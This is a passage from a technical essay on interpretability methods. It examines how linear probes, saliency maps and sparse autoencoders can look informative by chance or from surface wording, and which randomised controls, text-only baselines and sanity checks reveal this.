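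| 5 | 382 | 75% |
| 9 | 512 | 100% |

With nine features, a linear model can separate ten points whatever their labels. More generally, a linear model with *d* features can separate *N* points under any labeling when *N* is at most *d* + 1, and under half of the possible labelings when *N* is 2(*d* + 1).

The change from "always" to "never" gets sharper as *d* and *N* grow. Lecture notes titled *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give a normal approximation for large samples, which in the notation used here is *P* ≈ Φ((2(*d* + 1) − *N*) / √*N*). If a layer of a language model has 4,096 activations, a linear probe on that layer could almost certainly separate 7,500 randomly labelled sentences, but almost certainly couldn't separate 9,000.

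The formula also shows when separability is informative. With one feature and twenty flowers, random labels are separable about once in 26,000 times, so the gap in the botanist's petal lengths was probably not luck. With nineteen or more features, separability would have been guaranteed. Real data often violate general position, for example because features are yes/no answers or nearly copy each other, and the formula then gives an upper limit on the chance that random labels are separable.

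### What held-out examples catch and what they miss

The usual safeguard is to test the model on examples it was not trained on. This works well against random labels, because a model trained on labels chosen by coin toss will be right about half the time on new examples, even if it fits the training examples perfectly.

A model can score well by luck on a very small test set. With five held-out examples, a model that guesses gets all five right 3% of the time. If a researcher tries a probe on each of 20 layers and reports the best, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score by guessing is 47%, assuming the layers succeed or fail independently. If a probe gets nine out of ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 56% to almost 100%.

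Selecting among many features is a bigger problem. Suppose that five patients responded to a drug and five did not, and a researcher has 10,000 yes/no genetic markers for each of them, none related to the drug. If each marker is a fair coin toss, it matches all ten outcomes with probability 1/1,024. It is equally likely to get all ten exactly backwards, which is just as useful, since the researcher can read "no" as "responds". The expected number of perfect markers is

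10,000 × 2/1,024 ≈ 20

Any of the 20 would make a wonderfully readable model, a single yes/no question with no errors.

Holding out four of the patients helps only if the researcher chooses a marker before looking at their data. About 312 markers will fit the six training patients, and each has a 1 in 16 chance of also fitting the other four. A researcher who picks one marker and tests it will usually see it fail, but one who tries all 312 on the held-out patients will end up with the same 20 markers, with 100% accuracy on both training and test data. Testing on ten new patients would probably rule out all 20, since the chance that at least one is right about all ten is about 2%.

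A linear probe with far more activations than training examples can fit even random labels perfectly. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes to detect 148 kinds of object from the activations of an image network. Each probe had 100 training images, half of them containing the object, and far more activations than images. All 148 probes fitted their training images perfectly, but they averaged 81% accuracy on held-out images, where guessing would give 50%. Testing on held-out images wouldn't reveal a misleading cue that they share with the training images.

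The researchers then trained a second set of probes without any pictures of the target object. For horses, they used as positive examples images that contained no horse but that the first probe had classified as horses. These second probes averaged 74% accuracy on the same held-out images. Some of the false positives may have shared real features with the object, such as the legs of a cow, so backgrounds may not account for all of the 74%. Even so, high accuracy on held-out images doesn't show that a probe has learned the intended concept.

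### Probes on language models

Probes on language models are often trained on so few examples, relative to the number of dimensions, that by Cover's theorem a hyperplane could separate almost any labeling of them. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked 28 layers on each of six datasets and found a hyperplane that separated the training examples without error in 152 of the 168 combinations, or 90.5%. A simpler algorithm, the perceptron, found one in 144. Some fits did not converge, so Gao and colleagues treat the count as a diagnostic and not a definitive test. The true count is at least 152, because the only error an unfinished fit can make is to miss a separating hyperplane that exists.

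Separability in training barely predicts how well the probes work on new sentences. Two of the datasets, Cities (true and false statements about cities) and HateXplain (hate speech), were each separable at 26 of 28 layers. But when Gao and colleagues tested their probes on six language models, accuracy at the best layer was about 99% on Cities and 74% to 79% on HateXplain.

Having few examples also leaves the probe's direction poorly determined. Once a logistic regression separates its training data, doubling all the weights always reduces the loss, so no finite weights minimise it and the result depends on when the optimiser stops. Gao and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large weights and tune its strength on separate data. When they repeatedly dropped a fifth of the examples and refitted the probe, the median similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with the tuned penalty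 and 0.81 with a fixed one, where 1 means the same direction.

How researchers split the data can also affect comparisons between methods. In the CounterFact dataset, several statements can be about the same subject. With a random split, the probe from *RAPTOR* beat a more complex, nonlinear competitor by 1.94 percentage points. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about a subject in the same part of the split, the lead shrank to 0.01 points. Accuracy did not fall, so shared subjects apparently weren't inflating it, but there was no longer evidence that one method was better.

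Some probes use far fewer examples. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed a direction for "this is a test" from 16 pairs of prompts, which told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. They then used the direction to distinguish real chatbot conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark, with 100 of each in every test. The AUC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models. A control with a random direction indicated that not every direction would separate the two sets. But benchmark questions also differ from everyday conversations in topic and style, and measuring how much of the result comes from those differences would require a different control, such as a classifier that sees only the text.

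*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes how much such differences can matter when researchers use probes to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. One earlier probe had an AUC of 69.8% on a benchmark where the two groups of texts come from different dates, so their topics differ. Classifiers with no access to the model also do well on that benchmark. The same probe did little better than guessing on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, where both groups came from the same dataset. Its AUC was 54.0% when the questions appeared once in training and 51.9% when they appeared twice. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is not exact, but most of the first result may have come from the difference in dates.

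### Control tasks and selectivity

In language data, training and test sets nearly always share words, so a probe that seems to detect grammar might just identify each word and output its usual part of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a randomised control to measure a probe's ability to do this.

They studied ELMo, an early neural language model, on a standard collection of news text with 45 part-of-speech tags. To build the control task, they drew one random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, using roughly the same tag frequencies as in the real data. Every occurrence of the word then got that tag, whatever the context. "Cat" might always be an adverb, and "quickly" always a plural noun. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these random tags in new sentences. Knowing grammar is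 no help here, so the probe must learn each word's tag separately. A probe's selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are the results, in per cent, for three probes on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
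| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points higher on the random version, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the same kind of network did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Reducing the number of hidden units reliably helped, but dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not.

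Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

This also makes selectivity harder to interpret. The method assumes that success on random tags comes from the probe alone, but any probe will look unselective if word identity is easy to read from the activations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), for example, the paper's own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects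 that control tasks are also too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a complicated rule or many examples then scores worse, even if its final accuracy is high.

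Researchers still use control tasks and can adapt them to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an activation vector from a written chain of reasoning will help a model recover the right answer. Vectors from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position, so position still predicts the labels but nothing else about the vectors does. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

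A probe can be highly selective when it has only learned a simple cue, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property. Suppose a probe for negative film reviews only detects the word "terrible". It will be highly selective, because it will do well on real labels and badly on random ones, but counting words in the review would work just as well. Randomizing the labels breaks their link to simple cues as well as to the interesting structure. To find out whether the simple cues are enough, one has to train a classifier on them with the real labels.

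### Floors from the text alone

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, does this for several well-known probing results. The title refers to an *R²* of 0.6, which sounds respectable but could be no better than what simple properties of the input already predict. Garg puts each score between a floor, the best prediction from a stated set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best prediction from everything the model received. The probe's share of the headroom is

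*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This resembles Hand's share of the attainable improvement, but the starting point is higher than a majority guess.

Garg's test on scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, shows why the adjustment matters. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. A simple technical measurement, how thoroughly each cell was sequenced, already predicted the target with an *R²* of 0.60 on the first dataset but only 0.13 on the second. The ceiling was 0.97 on both, so the probes recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom, the gap between this baseline and the ceiling. Those percentages are much closer together than the raw scores.

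The ceiling can also change. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, then tested them on noisier data, which contained less information to recover. Garg had generated the data and so knew the exact ceiling, which fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but its share of the headroom rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower score was not evidence that the network's internal representation had got worse.

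Garg computed floors for published probes on language models from the text alone, by training several linear and nonlinear classifiers on counts of n-grams, which are short runs of letters or words. These counts extend the bag-of-words method, which counts words and ignores their order. The classifiers used the same training examples as the original probe, and Garg chose between them on separate validation data. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because it can't be estimated for most of these tasks.

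The table gives *R²* for locations and accuracy for everything else. Where there are two probe scores, they come from a smaller and a larger model.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| Coordinates of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
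| Othello squares: black, white or empty (linear) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares: mine, theirs or empty (linear) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 94% / 94% |

Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 models represent where places are. The spelling of a place's name predicts its location surprisingly well, but at world and US scale the probes recover most of the information that spelling doesn't provide. In New York City, borough names and street numbers predict location about as well as the larger model's activations do, and better than the smaller model's. There is therefore still evidence that the models have a map of the world, but largely not that they have a map of the city.

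In the board game Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves and reported that its activations represent the board. Garg's floor records who placed each disc but does not account for flips. A linear probe for black and white does worse than this floor, while one for "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, is almost perfect.

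Activations that fall below the floor might still add something new while losing some simple information. So Garg also trained linear probes on the disc placements and activations together. Adding the activations didn't improve the probes for black and white, but improved them by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "theirs", which supports the same conclusion.

The conclusion depends on the choice of floor. If the floor uses only the move number and the position of the square, the black-and-white probe recovers 33% of the headroom instead of scoring below the floor. Garg recommends stating the floor before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several floors when there is no obvious choice.

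Marks and Tegmark reported a direction in activations that separates true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, wording alone predicts truth little better than chance. But on statements comparing the size of two numbers, wording alone predicts truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on one of those datasets gives very little evidence that the activations represent truth.

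Transfer to a different subject is a much harder test. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison and tested on Spanish–English translations scored 97%, while the wording classifier scored 49%. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the probes scored 96% and 99% on negated translations, while the wording classifier scored 50%. Number words don't help in judging Spanish translations, so this is good evidence that the probes detect something more general than wording.

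But the training data had to include opposites. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on "larger than" statements and tested them on "smaller than" statements, accuracy was 7% in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter one. The wording classifier got 0%, because a cue that indicates truth in one dataset indicates falsehood in the other. The smaller model's probe had evidently learned a very similar cue.

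The claim about chatbot users weakened the most. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg's wording classifier scored 92% to 98%, and every probe's accuracy was within the classifier's margin of error. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text was meant to reveal that attribute. The classifier also relied partly on the writing style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained it on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. The chatbot may still represent these attributes internally, but these data can't show that it does.

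Garg's percentages are approximate because a better text classifier could raise the floors and reduce the probes' share, while a true ceiling below 1 would increase that share. The n-gram classifiers are also trained from scratch, so they can't link Lyon to France unless the training examples help. The headroom therefore includes everything the language model learned in its own training, even simple associations between words.

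A floor also has sampling error. Braun subtracted an estimated floor from probe scores to test whether models had memorised benchmark questions, and obtained one significant result (*p* = 0.0075). After accounting for the uncertainty in the floor, *p* was 0.0745, and Braun reported no evidence of memorisation. With a small test set, a probe score slightly above the estimated floor may be due to sampling error.

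### Queries written to mislead

When the wording of examples reveals the answer, a researcher can write new examples whose wording suggests the wrong one. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for probes that predict what a user's request requires of an AI agent. Each request has three yes/no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world, such as by making a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right, so guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

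Choo and colleagues trained linear probes on four language models using 1,600 requests. They trained three baselines on the same requests: a bag-of-words classifier that also counts pairs of words, an n-gram classifier, and a classifier on sentence embeddings from E5, a smaller pretrained language model. The E5 baseline partly addresses n-grams' lack of background knowledge.

On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes scored 92.5% to 94.8% and the baselines 83.3% to 86.0%, so most of the probes' apparent success could be achieved from the text. The misleading set had 220 requests. In one, the user writes that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the agent must check a live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

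| | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| N-grams | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |

The results still supported the claim that the probes detect more than surface wording. The Llama probe's lead over the best baseline grew from 8 points to 22, and the probes on the other three models scored between 58% and 62%. The probes were most robust at detecting whether a request changes anything in the world. Llama's probe was right on 97% of the misleading requests aimed at that label, compared with 79% for the bag-of-words classifier.

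Still, the probe lost a third of its accuracy when the wording became unhelpful, so it had been relying on some of the same cues. Its lead over the best baseline nearly tripled in percentage points, but shrank from 57% to 36% of the gap between that baseline and 100%. Language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, which may not resemble real users' confusing requests. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when choosing a tool.

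## Would the same explanation appear if the model had learned nothing?

Garg's text classifiers measure how much of a probe's score the wording alone could produce. Researchers can also keep the inputs, the method and the scoring the same, and replace what the model has learned with random numbers. Suppose someone trains a probe on a language model's activations and announces that the model represents sentiment. If the same kind of probe does equally well on a copy of the model with random weights, its score is no evidence that the model learned anything about sentiment. This comparison is a randomised control. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity uses another version, which randomises the labels and leaves the model alone.)

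### The control as a hypothesis test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the control into a formal test. Its null hypothesis is that the explanation fits the trained model no better than the same method's explanations fit random models.

1. Choose a number *T* that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out examples.
2. Run the method on the trained model and record *T*.
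3. Make *B* random versions of the model, and run the whole method again on each.
4. Compute *p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the trained model) / (*B* + 1).

If a probe scores 84% on the trained model, and three of 100 random versions of the model score at least 84%, then *p* = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level, however many random versions are used. Using fewer versions only raises the lowest possible *p*, which is 0.048 with 20 versions and 0.0099 with 100.

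The meaning of the result depends on what the researcher randomises. In the table, embeddings are the vectors that a language model looks up for each token (a word or piece of a word) before its layers process them.

| What is random | What a clear lead over the control suggests |
|---|---|
| All the model's weights | Training contributed to the score |
| The layers, but not the embeddings | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
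| The labels the model trained on | The explanation depends on how inputs relate to labels |
| Part of the explanation tool | Training that part of the tool contributed to the score |

A model that scores better than its random copies may still have a wrong explanation. If it doesn't score better, the score can't support the explanation, but the model may have learned a great deal that this method or this score missed.

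### Saliency maps and edge detectors

The best-known use of random weights in interpretability is a test of saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The simplest maps show the gradient, or how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, average it over dimmed copies of the image (integrated gradients), or discard negative values while working backwards through the network (Guided Backpropagation). GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

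Researchers had often judged saliency methods by how convincing their maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, in 17 stages, starting at the output. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed the same however much of the network was random, so they could not help anyone debug the model.

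With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird in a photograph was still visible in the map after several stages of randomization. But the signs of the pixel scores, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class, became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. A reader looking only at the map's brightness would have missed this change.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, so its explanation looked sensible even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

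Random networks produce such good pictures for simple reasons. Multiplying a gradient by the input gives zero wherever the pixel is zero, so a white digit on a black background will appear in the map whatever the gradient is. Convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, also tend to pick out edges. In a network with one random 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby filter outputs are positive. That pattern is constant across a uniform patch and changes at an edge, so the edges show up. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained model.

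The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy, so passing it is a modest achievement. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that its method is much more sensitive to random weights than gradient-times-input is. But a program that printed the network's weights as coloured dots would also be very sensitive to the weights, while teaching people nothing about the network.

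### The dead salmon and the random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found small regions of the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional content. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons, and when an analysis tests thousands of regions without that correction, some will appear significant by chance.

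The paper reproduces this with the language model BERT after replacing all its weights with random numbers. It takes 300 sentences from film reviews, averages BERT's activations over the tokens in each sentence, and correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review is positive. Several correlations are significant without correction. A probe on the same activations also predicts sentiment better than guessing.

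The paper does not expect the correlations to survive a standard correction. The probe is more interesting, because a random network really can help it classify reviews. Suppose that each word *w* has a random vector *v_w* and appears *c_w* times in a sentence of *n* words. The average vector is (1/*n*) Σ *c_w* *v_w*, and a linear probe with weights *u* turns it into

(1/*n*) Σ *c_w* (*u* · *v_w*)

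A linear probe on the average of random word vectors is a bag-of-words classifier that gives each word *w* the weight *u* · *v_w*, where *u* is the probe's weight vector and *v_w* is the word's vector. Training the probe can make that weight positive for "wonderful" and negative for "terrible", even though the network has learned nothing about either word. The random layers above the word vectors distort the average but don't necessarily destroy it.

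Comparing the network with guessing therefore credits it with information that was already in the text. The paper's appendix reports the results of using 100 randomised networks as the baseline instead.

In a sentiment test on 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers showed a rising trend. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because averaging over a whole sentence discards word order, which a trained network could use to tell "not good" from "good".

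For parts of speech, only the middle layers stayed significantly above the random networks, and the effect sizes were much smaller than against a simple baseline. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the token embeddings and is preserved even by random layers.

The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from Pythia-160m, a small open language model. These controls kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an *R²* of about 0.45, and random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So the trained layers contribute, but most of what a probe reads from the last layer was already in the embeddings. Because the embeddings were also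 trained, these controls don't measure how well a wholly untrained model would do.

The paper calls this kind of test a low bar. Even if an explanation fits the trained network better than a random one, several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to describe by hand, so researchers use language models. They show a model texts that activate a latent and ask it to describe the latent. In a separate prompt, they ask it to use that description to predict where the latent is active. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the latent's auto-interpretability score.

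Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score depends on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
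- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model at its actual starting point, before any training
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token, so that the same word never looks the same twice

In the last version, the descriptions were close to useless, as they should have been. The other three altered versions had scores much closer to the trained model's, and the scores overlapped on the largest model. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. A high average score can therefore come from words having consistent vectors, even if the network has learned nothing.

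Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure in their inputs. If an input *x* is a sum of a few entries from a dictionary *D*, so that *x* = *Dz* with most of *z* equal to zero, then multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

A random layer leaves the same few entries of *z* active and changes only their directions, so an SAE might find them after the layer as well as before it. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments these made even structureless random inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

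SAE researchers objected to the first version of the paper. In a LessWrong discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that latents active on a single token are the easiest to describe and predict. All three sample latents from random networks in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Leo Gao, who had worked on scaling SAEs, blamed the evaluation methods and bet that latents from random networks would be much worse.

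The commenters also noted that Anthropic had run this control in 2023 on a one-layer model. When the weights were random, the researchers found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and others that were active in arbitrary-looking subsets of contexts such as computer code. They couldn't find sensible interpretations for the second group, and concluded that training gives the activations richer structure than the text alone does.

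Heap and colleagues' own data support the objection. For each latent, they calculated the share *p_t* of its total activation that falls on each token *t*, and then the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p_t* log *p_t*

A latent that is active only on "file" has an entropy of zero, while one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was usually lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. So the SAEs did find something different in trained models, but the average auto-interpretability score did not reflect it. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

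Entropy is a rough measure, since a latent that is active on many unrelated tokens has high entropy without being abstract. A better control might test for something that no single token reveals. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of networks trained on chess games, which found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A single move doesn't give the position of all the pieces, so a latent that responds only to the move won't identify the position well.

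### Looking for 3,200 known directions

Another common measure of an SAE's quality is how well it reconstructs the activations. To test whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right latents, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) made artificial activations from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them, with random strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match how the activations were built.

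They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations. They measured recovery of each true direction by its highest cosine similarity to any learned direction, where 1 means the two are identical.

In the simpler setting, where all the directions were equally common, three of the architectures (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. With so many directions in so few dimensions, very different sets of 20 directions can add up to nearly the same vector.

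The fourth architecture, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. It allows exactly 20 active latents for every example, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit leaves fewer alternative solutions. TopK's result shows that an SAE can recover the true directions when the data are a sparse sum of them and the researcher knows how many are active, but nobody knows that number for a real language model.

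In the more realistic setting, the frequencies of the directions had a long tail, with the most common active in about 6% of examples and the rarest in about three per million. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%.

These last figures are less bad than they seem, because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common directions, and the most common 8% account for about 55% of all activity in this distribution. Finding them is enough to explain much of the variance. But a researcher looking for something rare, such as a latent for an unusual kind of dangerous request, could not tell from the explained variance that the SAE had missed it. The equal-frequency result is stronger evidence against using reconstruction as a measure, because there the three SAEs had no common directions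 to find.

The artificial directions were also independent of each other, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated directions. With 20 active latents, the average best similarity was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three, although all four explained at least 77% of the variance.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues switched to a randomised control. They left the language model as it was and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which contains the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions:

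- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each latent are random, and training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures: explained variance, auto-interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a property, such as the topic of a news story. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then gives Japan as Paris's country but still gives French as its language. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

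The headline scores look terrible for SAEs. The baselines reached 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these figures take the best baseline on each measure, and no single baseline achieves all of them. These are the results for a BatchTopK SAE with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google:

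| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The sparse probing result is the clearest problem. Guessing would score 0.50. The trained SAE scores 22 points above that, and the SAE with a frozen decoder scores 19 points above it. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept by chance, just as some of the 10,000 genetic markers matched the patients' outcomes. On a later layer of the same model, though, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.81 and the best baseline scored 0.76.

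The interpretability score depends on which texts activate a latent, and the encoder determines that. Both versions with a restricted decoder had a fully trainable encoder, so one would expect many of their latents to make sense. The relevant control is the version with a frozen encoder, which did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5, but that 30% still needs explaining.

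The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point *r* can be written as 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where training can set *u* to any direction perpendicular to *r*. The latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real direction in the model, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given direction lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, which rules out close matches but not partial ones.

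Tightening the limit to 0.95 cut the free part from 0.6 to about 0.3. Explained variance fell to 0.69 and causal editing to 0.68, but sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. The leeway therefore accounts for some of the baseline's success, but probably not most of it.

An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because the score averages complete failure at changing the intended fact with almost complete success at preserving the others. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B failed to train, explained none of the variance and scored 0.50 on sparse probing, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On that model and on the later layer of Gemma, the test has almost no headroom, so it can't show much about any SAE. The middle layer of Gemma does have headroom. If the baseline there is 0.5, the frozen decoder keeps only about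 a quarter of the trained SAE's gain, while the soft-frozen version keeps all of it.

Fully trained SAEs beat the baselines in most comparisons on sparse probing and causal editing, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far in describing the baselines as matching them. They ran each version three times and made 30 comparisons per measure across models, layers and baselines. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of the 30 on sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing. With only three runs each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of a tie. The trained SAEs also did better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, but in the synthetic test an SAE scored well on that measure while finding almost none of the right directions.

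Other SAE measures have problems too. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using two from the same benchmark suite. But a weak measure doesn't prove that the method has learned nothing. When Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of a TopK SAE on Gemma, it also stayed competitive with the fully trained version, and they took this to suggest that TopK's near-perfect recovery was an artefact of the synthetic data. That doesn't follow, because if the measures can't distinguish a good set of latents from a partly random one, the two versions would score about the same whether or not TopK had found the model's real directions. Korznikov and colleagues are more careful in their broader conclusion, where they describe the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs themselves.

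## Can people predict what the model will do?

An explanation can fit a trained model far better than it fits a random one and still teach its readers nothing. To find out whether people understand a model, researchers can ask them to predict its behaviour. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and a loan officer has studied an explanation of it. There are three common ways to test the officer:

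- forward prediction, where the officer sees a new applicant and predicts the model's answer
- prediction after a change, or counterfactual simulation, where the officer sees an applicant the model refused and predicts its answer if her income were $5,000 higher
- detection of mistakes, where the officer sees the model's answer and decides whether to follow it

Simulatability is how well people can predict the model's answers. Catching the model's mistakes is closer to what the bank needs, and people can be good at one task but bad at the other.

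### Apartment prices with two features or eight

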